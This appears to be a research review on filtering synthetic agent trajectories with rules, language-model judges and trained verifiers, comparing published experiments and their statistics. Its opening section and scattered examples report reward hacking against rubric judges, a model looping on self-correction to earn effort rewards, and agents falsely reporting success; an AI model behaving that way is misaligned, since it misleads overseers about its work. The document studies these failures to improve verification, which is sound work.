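Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers reward responses for meeting the criteria in a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B deciding which criteria each response met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses, but its judgments were not used in training.

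Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated the share, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

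With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit to responses that covered only one of two required points, or read claims into responses that didn't contain them. This fits the earlier evidence that language models share many of their mistakes.

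The rubrics caused a further problem, even when the model was trained with the stronger judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the required content, but its responses were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Even a perfect judge would reward such responses if the rubric doesn't penalise these faults.

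*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* found a similar problem in mathematics. Its rubric rewarded visible effort such as self-correction, and in 48.1% of its attempts on a competition test, one trained model kept rewriting and rechecking steps, often without finishing.

### Using a rule to limit a learned score

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, combines a rule with a reward model, which learns to give each solution a numerical score. They first compared the two on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The best rule accepted no incorrect answers, but it accepted only 68.4% of the correct ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct.

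In HERO, the rule divides the attempts at a problem into accepted and rejected, and the reward model ranks the attempts within each group. Let $u$ be an attempt's position in its group, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects the attempt} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

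With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.05, rejected attempts receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, a wrong answer that the rule rejects can't receive a higher reward than an accepted one, however high the reward model scores it. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

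The ranking within groups matters when the rule gives every attempt at a problem the same verdict. Reinforcement learning that compares attempts would then learn nothing from that problem, whereas HERO still favours the better attempts. The protection is weaker in this case, though, because if the rule rejects every attempt, the reward model alone determines which ones training favours.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on either 2,000 problems with easy-to-check answers or 2,000 with hard-to-check ones. Before this training, it scored 48.2 on easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on hard-to-check ones.

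| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every comparison, although its lead over the reward model was small when the training answers were hard to check. On those answers, training with the rule alone made the model slightly worse on easy-to-check tests. Replacing the 7B reward model with a 72B one made little difference. Training became unstable when the researchers blended the two signals without separating the groups.

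A filter could apply the same idea by using the rule to determine which trajectories qualify and the learned score to choose among them. Tao and colleagues tested the idea only in reinforcement learning, so its benefit for filtering is unproven.

### One-off filters, repeated rounds and many samples

A developer who filters a fixed batch once avoids most of the exploitation described above, because the generator has not adapted to the filter. Precision on a labelled sample of that batch is a fair guide to the quality of the training set. The fine-tuned verifier that failed as a reward might work well for this, since combined with the rule, it had 98.3% precision on ordinary answers.

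However, developers often train the generator by reinforcement learning before it writes any trajectories. If a similar judge supplied the reward, the generator may already have learned to write responses that such judges overrate. The shared mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found make this plausible, but their study didn't test it.

Repeated rounds of filtering and training again favor faults that the filter misses. A fault that it never catches becomes more common relative to good trajectories each round, and false rejections of good trajectories speed up the increase. If there is one such fault for every 100 good trajectories at the start, a filter that accepts 85% of good trajectories would leave about two per 100 after five rounds. A stricter filter that accepts 56% would leave about 18.

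Sampling many attempts per task and keeping only the highest-scoring one can have a similar effect without retraining. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a fault that earns the top score. The chance of sampling at least one such attempt is 0.8% with eight attempts and 64% with 1,024.

If the developer keeps every accepted attempt, sampling more attempts does not change precision, but it can make a dataset appear to cover a hard task when nearly all of its examples of that task are wrong. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is good, and the checker accepts 80% of good attempts and 3% of bad ones. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 39% with 16 attempts and 98% with 128. In both cases, about 97% of accepted attempts are bad.

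Mang and colleagues observed something similar with real solutions. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model trained on final answers reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but Gemini judged at least one of those solutions sound on only 26.7%. An answer-only filter would have had no sound solution to keep for more than half of the problems with a correct answer, though the true share may be smaller because Gemini wrongly rejects some sound solutions. The model trained with rubric scores reached the correct answer on about 84% of the problems and produced a solution Gemini judged sound on 62.6%.

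Selection by a good verifier can still be very useful. When Kwok and colleagues used their scoring method to choose among several attempts, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0% on one set of competition problems and from 52.0% to 73.3% on another. These figures count correct final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound.

A developer who filters repeatedly or samples heavily needs fresh labels, because the checker's acceptance rate can rise while the data gets worse. Labeling is most informative for newly accepted trajectories from tasks where very few attempts passed, because those are the most likely to have been accepted wrongly.

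## Training experiments that compare rules, models and both

A developer has to train agents to find out whether a checker's filtering produces a better one, because labelled samples only show how often the checker is right. In the usual experiment, developers filter one pool of trajectories in several ways, train a copy of the same model on each filtered set, and give every copy the same test. At the refund desk, one copy would learn from the runs the rule accepts, another from the runs the judge accepts, and a third from the runs both accept. A fourth copy, trained on the whole pool, would show whether filtering helped.

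### Other reasons why scores differ

Filters keep different amounts of data. In the earlier example with 1,000 trajectories, the judge kept 650, the rule 376 and the combination about 300, so the copy of the model trained on the combination's output might do worst simply because it had the fewest examples. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 12.4% after training on all the synthetic command-line trajectories but 5.06% after training only on the successful ones, and attributes the drop to the loss of more than half of the data.

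Equal-sized training sets remove this problem, but they show only which filter picks better examples. Training on everything each filter keeps shows which one makes the best use of a given pool, because the result then also reflects the good runs that a strict filter discards.

Filters also change how hard the remaining tasks are. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sets of 70,000 synthetic programming solutions. Requiring solutions to pass two unit tests instead of one raised the model's average score by 3 points. Requiring more than two lowered it and left fewer hard problems in the data. They then relaxed the filter and varied only the mix of problems. A set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems beat the reverse mix by 6 points, so a filter can raise or lower the score by several points without selecting better solutions.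 To control for the mix of problems, they also compared training on passing and failing solutions to the same 41,000 problems, and the passing ones gave a score 3 points higher.

Two scores can differ by chance alone. In *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested nine models eight times each on 145 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for the eight-run averages were 2 to 5 points wide, which implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 1 to 3 points. Retraining the model or choosing other tasks would add variation. *SERA* (2026) compares coding agents trained on data filtered at four levels of strictness and finds no significant difference (p = 0.066). This is weak evidence that strictness doesn't matter, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

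Finally, the test itself can favour one of the filters. Suppose a judge accepts runs in which a shopping agent puts cereal in the basket, never checks out, and reports having bought it. An agent trained on those runs learns to do the same, and if a similar judge scores the test, it counts these failures as successes.

Researchers can control most of these factors. *Interlock* (2026), for example, compares two judges while keeping the pool, the judges' underlying model and the amount of training data the same. Comparisons of rules with judges have been less tightly controlled.

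### ToolACE: adding one layer at a time

In *ToolACE*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated conversations in which an assistant calls functions. They drew on 26,507 tools, including many that a language model had invented. Language models played the user, the assistant and the tools.

The rule layer never runs a call, which saves time and suits tools that exist only as definitions. It has four groups of rules:

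- The tool's definition must follow a standard format and contain all the necessary fields.
- Each call must match the definition of a tool on the list.
- The conversation must be complete, with no overlong replies, invalid characters or mixing of languages.
- The parts of the record must fit together. For example, each tool response has to follow its call and name the same tool.

In the model layer, three language-model agents each check one thing. The first checks whether the assistant invented any argument values, the second whether its replies complete the user's task and follow the instructions, and the third whether the simulated tool response agrees with the tool's definition. Liu and colleagues split the work because a model that judged the whole example at once often did badly. They don't report how much the split helped, but Meta's later verifier for simulated phones improved a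 lot when its model was given only narrow questions.

In the refund desk example, the questions about values and replies could catch the same faults as the earlier sample prompt, as long as the instructions include the refund procedure. The question about tool responses would catch a catalogue entry with the wrong fields, but not a convincing policy for a kettle that doesn't exist.

To test the layers, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unverified data, on data that had passed the rules, and on data that had passed both the rules and the model layer. Filtering with the rules improved overall accuracy, and adding the model layer improved it further.

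Each layer removed examples, so the winning dataset was also the smallest. Its lead therefore can't come from having more data, but it might come from a different mix of examples. In another experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 25,000 examples and replaced one type of example at a time. The overall score fell from 58.2 to 50.6 without examples of parallel calls, and to 42.7 without the varied examples that include requests no tool can serve. Even a modest shift in these proportions during filtering could have affected the result.

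The test also scored only the function calls made in response to single requests, so it missed part of what the filters check. An agent that invented promises in its replies would have lost no points. The experiment included no dataset filtered by the model layer alone, so it can't show whether the rules were still necessary once the model had checked the data.

### BrowserForge: a rule, a judge and rewritten reasoning

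In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained on data from each filter separately. They collected 203,238 web-agent trajectories, each on a different site. For each site, Qwen3-VL-235B proposed three tasks and picked the one that looked most feasible, and an agent then attempted it.

The rule discards a run if its actions are malformed or if it doesn't end with the "finish" action. The judge, again Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the task and the last three screenshots and assesses whether the agent succeeded. Together, the rule and the judge kept about 30% of the recorded steps. Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, then rewrote the reasoning in 200,000 of these steps to give it a uniform style.

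The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on each version of the data and tested each resulting model on 300 tasks on live websites. The number of tasks solved can be calculated from the percentages.

| Training data | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 77 |
| Raw trajectories | 24.0% | 72 |
| Rule only | 27.0% | 81 |
| Judge only | 29.0% | 87 |
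| Rule and judge | 31.0% | 93 |
| Rule and judge, reasoning rewritten | 33.3% | 100 |

The success rates fall in the order one would hope for, but neighbouring rows differ only slightly. With 300 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Testing all the models on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but a lead of six tasks would still be statistically significant only if the better agent solved every task the other solved, plus six more. Agents on live websites are rarely that consistent. The experiment therefore can't establish that the judge beat the rule, or that the two together beat the judge alone.

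Larger gaps are more convincing. The model trained on data from the complete pipeline solved 28 more tasks than the one trained on raw data, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. With the two filters but no rewriting, the gap was 21 tasks, which is borderline significant. Rewriting the reasoning therefore added seven tasks, about as many as adding the rule to the judge did, although rewriting removes no bad runs.

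Tang and colleagues don't give the size of each training set. In a separate test, training on half of the fully cleaned data gave a success rate of only 27.3%, so a difference in size could easily have a larger effect than the gap between the rule and the judge. Size is less likely to explain the combination's lead, because the combination had fewer examples than either filter alone if each variant used all the data that passed its filters.

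The scoring is also open to doubt, because an automatic judge, WebJudge-7B, decided which test runs had succeeded, and it may make the same mistakes as the judge that filtered the data. Tang and colleagues classified 100 test runs of the best 4-billion-parameter agent. They counted only 11 as completed tasks and attributed most of the others to repeated clicking, scrolling or going back. WebJudge-7B gave the same agent a success rate of 33.3%. Some runs may have reached the goal despite the repetition, but the gap is large enough that human labels would be useful.

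The rule in this experiment was also very weak, because an agent that gave up and announced success would pass as long as it used the right action for the announcement. A rule that checked what the agent had achieved might have done better than the judge.

### WorkForge: averaging two scores

WorkForge, described in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), has much stronger rules. Its agents do office work in folders of real files, and each task has its own criteria. Programs check exact values and the state of the output files, and a language model scores the open-ended criteria from 0 to 10.

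In one task, the agent analyses decades of stock-market data and prepares a briefing for an investment committee. One program confirms that the spreadsheet opens and contains data. Another looks for July 1989, the month when the emerging-markets data begin. The language model judges whether the agent compared regions over the same period and kept annual returns out of its monthly statistics. The task has eight criteria for programs and 15 for the model.

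The researchers built three training sets of 1,000 trajectories from the same pool. The first required a score of at least 0.7 out of 1 from the language model, the second applied that threshold to the score from the programs, and the third applied it to the average of the two scores. They trained the same base model on each set and tested it on two benchmarks of professional work, Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents.

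| Selection | Agents' Last Exam, score | Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | APEX-Agents, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 15.6 | 4.8% | 11.2 |
| Programs only | 14.9 | 4.8% | 10.9 |
| Average of both | 22.1 | 11.4% | 15.4 |

Averaging the scores is less strict than requiring both checkers to approve, because a high score from one can offset a low score from the other. A run with 1.0 from the programs and 0.4 from the language model passes, so a briefing with correct numbers and a poor argument can enter the training set. A run with 0.8 from the programs and 0.5 from the language model fails, although it would have passed on the programs' score alone.

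An average of 0.7 requires at least one of the two scores to reach 0.7, so every run in the third set would have qualified for one of the other sets. If better selection explains the third set's lead, the benefit must come from leaving out runs that one checker scored high and the other scored low.

The pass rates rest on very few tasks. The percentages fit a benchmark of about 105 tasks, of which the agents would have passed 5, 5 and 12, with one attempt per task. If two agents were equally good and their results were independent, a gap of at least seven tasks would arise about 13% of the time. Pure luck is less likely given that the third set led on both benchmarks and that the scores carry more information than pass rates because they give partial credit. However, the paper gives no margins of error.

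*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* also reports that a random sample of 1,000 trajectories from the full collection produced a score of about 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam. Selecting by either selection score alone therefore seems to have given no improvement over random sampling, yet selecting by their average surprisingly added more than 6 points.

Differences in the kinds of trajectories could partly explain the third set's lead. Agents in the collection ran on either Claude Code or OpenClaw. Training on 8,000 Claude Code trajectories gave a score 8.1 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, which itself runs on Claude Code, than training on 8,000 OpenClaw trajectories. The OpenClaw data did better on APEX-Agents, so an excess of Claude Code runs in the third set would not explain its lead on both benchmarks. Length is harder to rule out, because training on 1,000 runs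 of 41 to 60 turns gave a score 4.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam than training on 1,000 runs of up to 20 turns. If the average favoured longer runs, some of the third set's lead would have come from their length. Matching the three sets for length and agent program would have settled this.

### RSI-Dojo: behaviour and results

The largest reported gain comes from agents that train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected trajectories in which an agent receives a base model and a benchmark, chooses training data, trains the model and submits the result.

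The outcome filter is a rule that compares two measured scores and keeps a run only if the submitted model measurably improves on the target task. The behaviour filter uses a rubric to remove runs that end without a usable model or show bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at what went wrong. A program could detect a missing model, but a person or a language model would have to read the run to notice the lack of diagnosis. The paper doesn't say which of them applied the rubric. The experiment therefore compares an outcome check with a process check, and probably also a rule with a model.

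The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on each version of the data. The test had 12 assignments, each pairing one of three base models with one of four benchmarks. A score of 0 means the agent failed to improve the base model, and 100 means it matched or beat the developer's instruction-tuned version.

| Filter | Overall | Competition mathematics | Function calling | School mathematics | Programming |
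|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 0.00 | 46.23 | 47.50 | 28.90 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 4.12 | 32.62 | 39.88 | 27.89 |
| Both | 53.29 | 0.00 | 95.05 | 69.49 | 48.62 |

All three agents did far better than the original model, which scored 5.80. More than half of the combination's large lead comes from function calling. The function-calling score averages only three assignments, so one or two more successes would be enough to produce the gap. Without function calling, the combination scores 39.4, compared with 25.5 for the behaviour filter and 24.0 for the outcome filter.

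The overall scores are also very uncertain. If the 12 results behind each average have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when many attempts either fail or nearly match the developer's version, each average would have a standard error of about 12 points. The difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 16 points, or somewhat less because the assignments are the same. A lead of 23 points is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

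The outcome and behaviour filters plausibly select for different qualities, since an agent can raise a score with a careless method or fail to raise it with a careful one. The agent trained with the outcome filter alone completed a successful training run in only 10 of the 12 assignments, while the other two agents did so in all 12. This suggests that training with the behaviour filter made agents more reliable, although a difference of two assignments is weak evidence.

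The outcome filter also removed difficult tasks. Gao and colleagues report that few attempts at hard mathematics passed because they rarely produced a measurable improvement. They attribute to this their agent's weakness in competition mathematics, where the agent trained with both filters scored zero. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the sets that passed only one filter, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of data or the mix of tasks.

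### What the four experiments support

The combination of rules and models came first in all four experiments. If the choice of filter made no difference, the combination would come first among the three options in all four about once in 81 times. That figure overstates the evidence for combining them, though, because each team had built its pipeline around both filters before testing it. A team whose combination did worse might have changed the pipeline or left the comparison out.

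| Experiment | Tasks in the test | Lead of the combination over the best single filter |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserForge | 300 | 2.0 points |
| WorkForge, Agents' Last Exam | About 105 | 6.5 points |
| RSI-Dojo | 12 | 22.6 points |

The lead is larger on the smaller tests, as chance would tend to produce, although the three tests also measure different things. Combining a rule and a model is probably better than using either alone, as the earlier calculations predict for checkers that make different mistakes, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

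It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from using two kinds of checker. Requiring approval from two filters is stricter than requiring one, and a single judge with a higher threshold might have produced equally good data. None of the four experiments included such a judge. For WorkForge, the researchers could have compared filtering on the average score with filtering on one score at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, using sets of the same size.

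The evidence comparing rules with models is even weaker. The judge led the rule by 2 points in BrowserForge and by less than 1 in WorkForge, and the behaviour filter led the outcome filter by 4.5 points in RSI-Dojo. All of these gaps are small enough to be chance. The rules also had little in common. One looked for a closing action, another checked file contents, and another measured a trained model. None resembled the refund desk's rule against paying before checking eligibility.

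The experiment by Gureja and colleagues on programming solutions is better controlled, with 70,000 examples in every set and three training runs for each. Its result depended on which unit tests served as the rule. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each picked solutions they judged correct, without running any code. Models trained on their selections did better than a model trained on solutions that passed simple unit tests, but only about as well as one trained on solutions that passed richer tests. A language model wrote both kinds of test. It wrote the simple ones from the problem description alone, and experts judged only 21% of a sample both correct and complete. For the richer ones, it was also given a candidate solution and looked for cases the simple tests had missed.

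The solutions selected by the judges and by the richer tests overlapped by only about a third, yet models trained on either set were equally good. Each method evidently accepted many useful solutions that the other missed, so a developer who keeps only what both accept could lose a lot of good data. Gureja and colleagues didn't train a model on the overlap or on all the solutions that at least one method accepted.

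## Training experiments on how much filtering helps and what the verifier sees

Before choosing between a rule-based checker and a language-model verifier, a developer can test whether filtering helps at all. The test compares a model trained only on the accepted attempts with one trained on every attempt. Filtering gives the first model better examples but fewer of them.

### Filtered against unfiltered data

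Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, ran this comparison on two sets of command-line tasks. They start from public recordings of agents working in a terminal. A program replays the recorded file operations to restore each file to its state before the agent changed it, and an agent supplies whatever is missing. A model then writes new tasks for the rebuilt workspace. In harder tasks, the agent has to study the codebase in a second workspace, which it can't change, and build one of its features into the first.

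The verifier is a set of unit tests. For each task, an agent writes the tests from the task description and files, and debugs them by running them. A program then runs the tests on the files the solving agent left, and the pipeline keeps that agent's run only if every test passes. This is a rule-based outcome check, but a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the tests as well as the tasks and solutions, so the same misreading of a task could appear in both the solution and the tests.

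The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on each version of the data and averaged six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Training data | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 46.2 |
| One workspace, all runs | 35,100 | 56.0 |
| One workspace, runs that passed | 25,400 | 56.4 |
| Two workspaces, all runs | 7,100 | 53.2 |
| Two workspaces, runs that passed | 3,500 | 55.4 |

Filtering made almost no difference on the easier tasks but added 2.2 points on the harder ones, despite halving the training data. The filter had more to remove from the harder tasks, where 51% of the runs had failed their tests, compared with 28% on the easier ones. Scores varied by 2 to 3 points from one evaluation to the next. If those figures are standard deviations, the 2.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

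In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found a larger benefit from filtering with a model-based verifier. Gemini 3 Pro explored six websites, wrote 3,000 tasks for them, attempted the tasks and judged its own attempts, accepting 2,322 of 2,999 runs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on different selections of the runs and tested it on 381 WebArena tasks.

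| Training data | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.0% |
| All runs | 2,999 | 37.0% |
| Accepted runs, small sample | 715 | 37.0% |
| Accepted runs, larger sample | 1,430 | 40.2% |
| All accepted runs | 2,322 | 41.5% |

The best set contains only the accepted runs, and the unfiltered set adds the 677 rejected ones. Adding them lowered the success rate by 4.5 points, or about 17 tasks. The rejected runs may have influenced training more than their number suggests. They increased the number of runs by only 29%, but the paper reports 40% more training data, probably because failed runs tend to be longer.

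Each success rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance may account for some of the gap. In another test, 600 accepted runs gave 37.8%, slightly more than the 715 runs did, which suggests how much the scores vary. The benchmark's own programs scored the agents, so the gap can't come from a test judge that has the same biases as the filter. Lù and Reddy didn't compare their judge's verdicts with human labels, so its false acceptance rate is unknown.

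### What failed attempts can still teach

Training on unfiltered data helped in both studies. Even training on the two-workspace set, where about half of the runs had failed, raised the score by 7 points. Filtering added a further, smaller gain.

A failed run can be useful because fine-tuning imitates its individual steps, and most of them may be good. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, and one bad step is enough to fail the task. About 45% of its 30-step runs will fail, but 96% of the steps in those failed runs will be correct. In those correct steps, the agent reads the right files, writes valid calls and interprets error messages. This would explain why training on failed runs alone helped so much in the experiments by Slinko and colleagues.

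In mathematics, a failed solution is usually less useful because later steps build on the mistake. In the data that *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* describes, only about half of the steps in responses with wrong answers were correct. The correct steps often come first, as when a solver sets up the right equation and then makes an algebra error.

The written reasoning also helps the agent learn. When Lù and Reddy removed it from the accepted runs, the trained agent's success rate fell from 41.5% to 33.6%, a larger drop than adding the failed runs with their reasoning intact had caused. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the rate to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8%, below the untrained model. A model evidently learns from the form of a record too, so a passage that breaks off mid-thought trains it to do the same.

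Some of the rejected runs are good throughout, because checkers also make false rejections.

Failures that the agent later repairs are especially useful. Wu and colleagues also generated longer sessions, in which a simulated user makes up to six further requests. Tests run after every round, and if they fail, the user complains about the problem in ordinary language. The pipeline cuts failed rounds from the end of a session but keeps those the agent later repaired. Of the 3,079 sessions it kept, 69.6% contain a repaired failure. When the researchers generated the same amount of data without this checking, the trained agent scored 18.8 instead of 21.0 on a test of multi-round programming. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the repaired failures, because the tests also influenced what the simulated user asked for.

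The ending is usually the worst part of a failed run to train on, because the agent may give up or report a success that never happened. An ideal filter would exclude only the bad steps from training, but even the GPRM verifier often failed to locate the first bad step.

The source of the trajectories can matter more than whether they were filtered. Wu and colleagues trained one model on 35,800 of the original public recordings, and its average score with two agent programs fell from 47.0 to 36.7. They then had Qwen3.7-Max attempt the tasks recovered from those recordings. Training on all of these attempts, without checking any, raised the score to 52.1. Lù and Reddy saw a similar effect when they trained an older student model on accepted runs from three Gemini models. Runs from Gemini 3 Pro gave a success rate of 36.2%, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.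 A developer with poor trajectories may therefore gain more by generating new ones with a better-suited model than by filtering the old ones.

### A verifier trained on cases where a rule and a committee agree

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to filter customer-service conversations. They call the result Tool-Verifier-7B. Its training examples come from simulated conversations about a shop's orders, and two checks supply the labels:

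- A program runs the agent's tool calls and a set of reference calls from the same starting database, then compares the end states.
- A committee of language models reads the conversation turn by turn. It assesses whether the simulated user behaved consistently, whether the agent showed common sense and whether each tool call suited the situation.

Sun and colleagues label a conversation good if it passes both checks and bad if it fails both, and they leave out conversations on which the checks disagree. This gives cleaner labels but removes some of the most instructive cases. The refund without an eligibility check would pass the database comparison and fail a careful reading, so the verifier would never train on it.

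The verifier can still catch some faults of this kind. In one printed example, a customer wants to exchange a black speaker for a red one, and the agent changes the order without listing the details and asking for confirmation. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the conversation, while Tool-Verifier-7B rejected it because the confirmation was missing.

To measure the verifiers' accuracy, three annotators with doctorates in engineering labelled 165 conversations and rated 60 of them good. Each verifier judged every conversation five times, and the majority verdict counted as its answer.

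| Verifier | Precision | Recall (good runs kept) | Bad runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.0% | 88.3% | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8% | 82.0% | 38 |
| Tool-Verifier-7B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 20 |

The trained verifier, Tool-Verifier-7B, let through about half as many bad conversations as GPT-4o but rejected more good ones. The benchmark is too small to determine which has higher precision. Their 95% confidence intervals for precision overlap, running from about 56% to 78% for Tool-Verifier-7B and from 46% to 67% for GPT-4o.

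The published counts also contain errors. Every verifier judged the same 165 conversations, so the number of good ones should be the same in each row. Adding the good ones that each verifier accepted and rejected gives 60 for Tool-Verifier-7B, 61 for GPT-4o, 67 for Qwen3-32B and 73 for Llama-3.1-70B. The difference of one between Tool-Verifier-7B and GPT-4o hardly affects their comparison. But the totals are 42 and 49 for two versions of the verifier trained without one of the checks, which makes those rows too unreliable for their purpose of showing how much each check contributes.

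Sun and colleagues then filtered two pools of synthetic conversations, one about retail and one about airlines, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on what each verifier kept. They tested the agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For the results in this table, each verifier gave one verdict per conversation.

| Verifier | Retail runs kept | Retail score | Airline runs kept | Airline score |
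|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,658 | 16.6 | 5,759 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained to verify | 4,190 | 19.1 | 4,595 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,312 | 20.8 | 5,215 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3,459 | 25.2 | 2,647 | 30.9 |
| Tool-Verifier-7B | 2,971 | 28.3 | 1,814 | 37.5 |

The first row may show the original Qwen2.5-7B without further training. The paper's table presents the row as the result of training on all the data, but the text describes the retail figure as the original model's score, and the airline figure matches that model's score elsewhere in the paper. The second row is a safer stand-in for unfiltered data, since that verifier kept 90% of the retail runs.

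Even against that baseline, the best filter added 9 points in retail and 23 in airlines, far more than filtering added in the command-line and web experiments. The airline result is more impressive because the verifier had trained only on retail conversations. It had an advantage in retail because its labels came from the benchmark's own shop database.

With single verdicts, Tool-Verifier-7B's selection leads GPT-4o's by about 3 points in retail, and each score has a reported spread of about 2. The difference is clearer with the majority of five verdicts, where Tool-Verifier-7B's selection gave 34.2 and GPT-4o's gave 26.9. Voting also led Tool-Verifier-7B to accept more retail runs, 3,295 instead of 2,971.

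The accuracy figures and the training results are hard to reconcile. Tool-Verifier-7B accepted 72% of good conversations and 19% of bad ones on the benchmark. If it did the same in the retail pool, the 3,295 accepted runs would imply that 98% of the pool was good before filtering. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 93%. A filter could hardly improve such a pool, yet the scores rose a lot. The verifiers' acceptance rates most likely differ between the benchmark and the pool, which is a reason to label a sample of the data a filter will process.

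Scores also tended to rise as the number of accepted runs fell. Sun and colleagues didn't train on random subsets of the same sizes, and the stricter verifiers may have changed the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the runs. The comparison shows that the stricter verifiers' selections worked better, but it doesn't fully explain why.

A smaller test used ToolACE's published data, which rules and language models had already filtered. Tool-Verifier-7B rejected another 20% of it. With that data removed, the trained agent's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.0%, from 4.0% to 5.5% and from 7.5% to 12.0% on three sets of 200 multi-turn tasks, and stayed at 9.0% on a fourth. These gains are only 3 to 9 tasks per set, so they are at best weak evidence that the extra filtering helps.

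### Hints and scripts for the judge

A judge's verdict also depends on the evidence it sees. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro write tasks, each with a hint about the expected outcome, such as a confirmation message on the settings page. The judge saw the hint, but the agent did not. Without the hints, the same judge changed its verdict on 21% of the runs.

They then trained on 600 runs accepted with hints and on 600 accepted without them. The success rates were 37.8% and 35.4%, a gap of about nine tasks, which could easily be chance. The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of 144 of the changed verdicts, so it is unclear whether the hints mainly prevented false acceptances or false rejections.

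*Interlock* tests a larger change: letting the judge run scripts. Its tasks imitate office work such as closing a payroll or planning a training schedule. The median task has 17 source files and a rubric of 30 criteria. Qwen3.6-27B attempted every task five times. Two judges then filtered these attempts, using the same underlying model, rubrics and acceptance rule. The first judge received the initial files, the final files and their differences as text. The second could open the files and write and run its own checks. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on equal amounts of data from each judge's selection.

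| Test | Untrained | Text-only judge | Judge with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, tasks passed | 14.3% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| JobBench Main, score | 14.1 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| JobBench Easy, score | 54.5 | 56.5 | 61.1 |
| Harvey LAB, criteria met | 74.0% | 75.3% | 77.9% |

AutomationBench covers business tasks across several applications, JobBench covers professional documents, and Harvey LAB covers legal work. The agent trained on data filtered by the judge with scripts scored highest on all four measures. On AutomationBench, it passed about 110 of 600 tasks, compared with 79 for the text-only judge's agent. If the two agents were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, though a second training run of each might have changed the gap. The text-only judge's agent passed only seven fewer tasks than the untrained model, so there is little reason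 to think its training data did harm.

Scripts matter partly because of what the rubrics check. About 41% of the criteria require recalculating something, such as a total or the hours in a schedule, and another 11% require comparing the initial and final files. A language model that does this by reading can easily accept a plausible but wrong number, while a short script computes the exact value.

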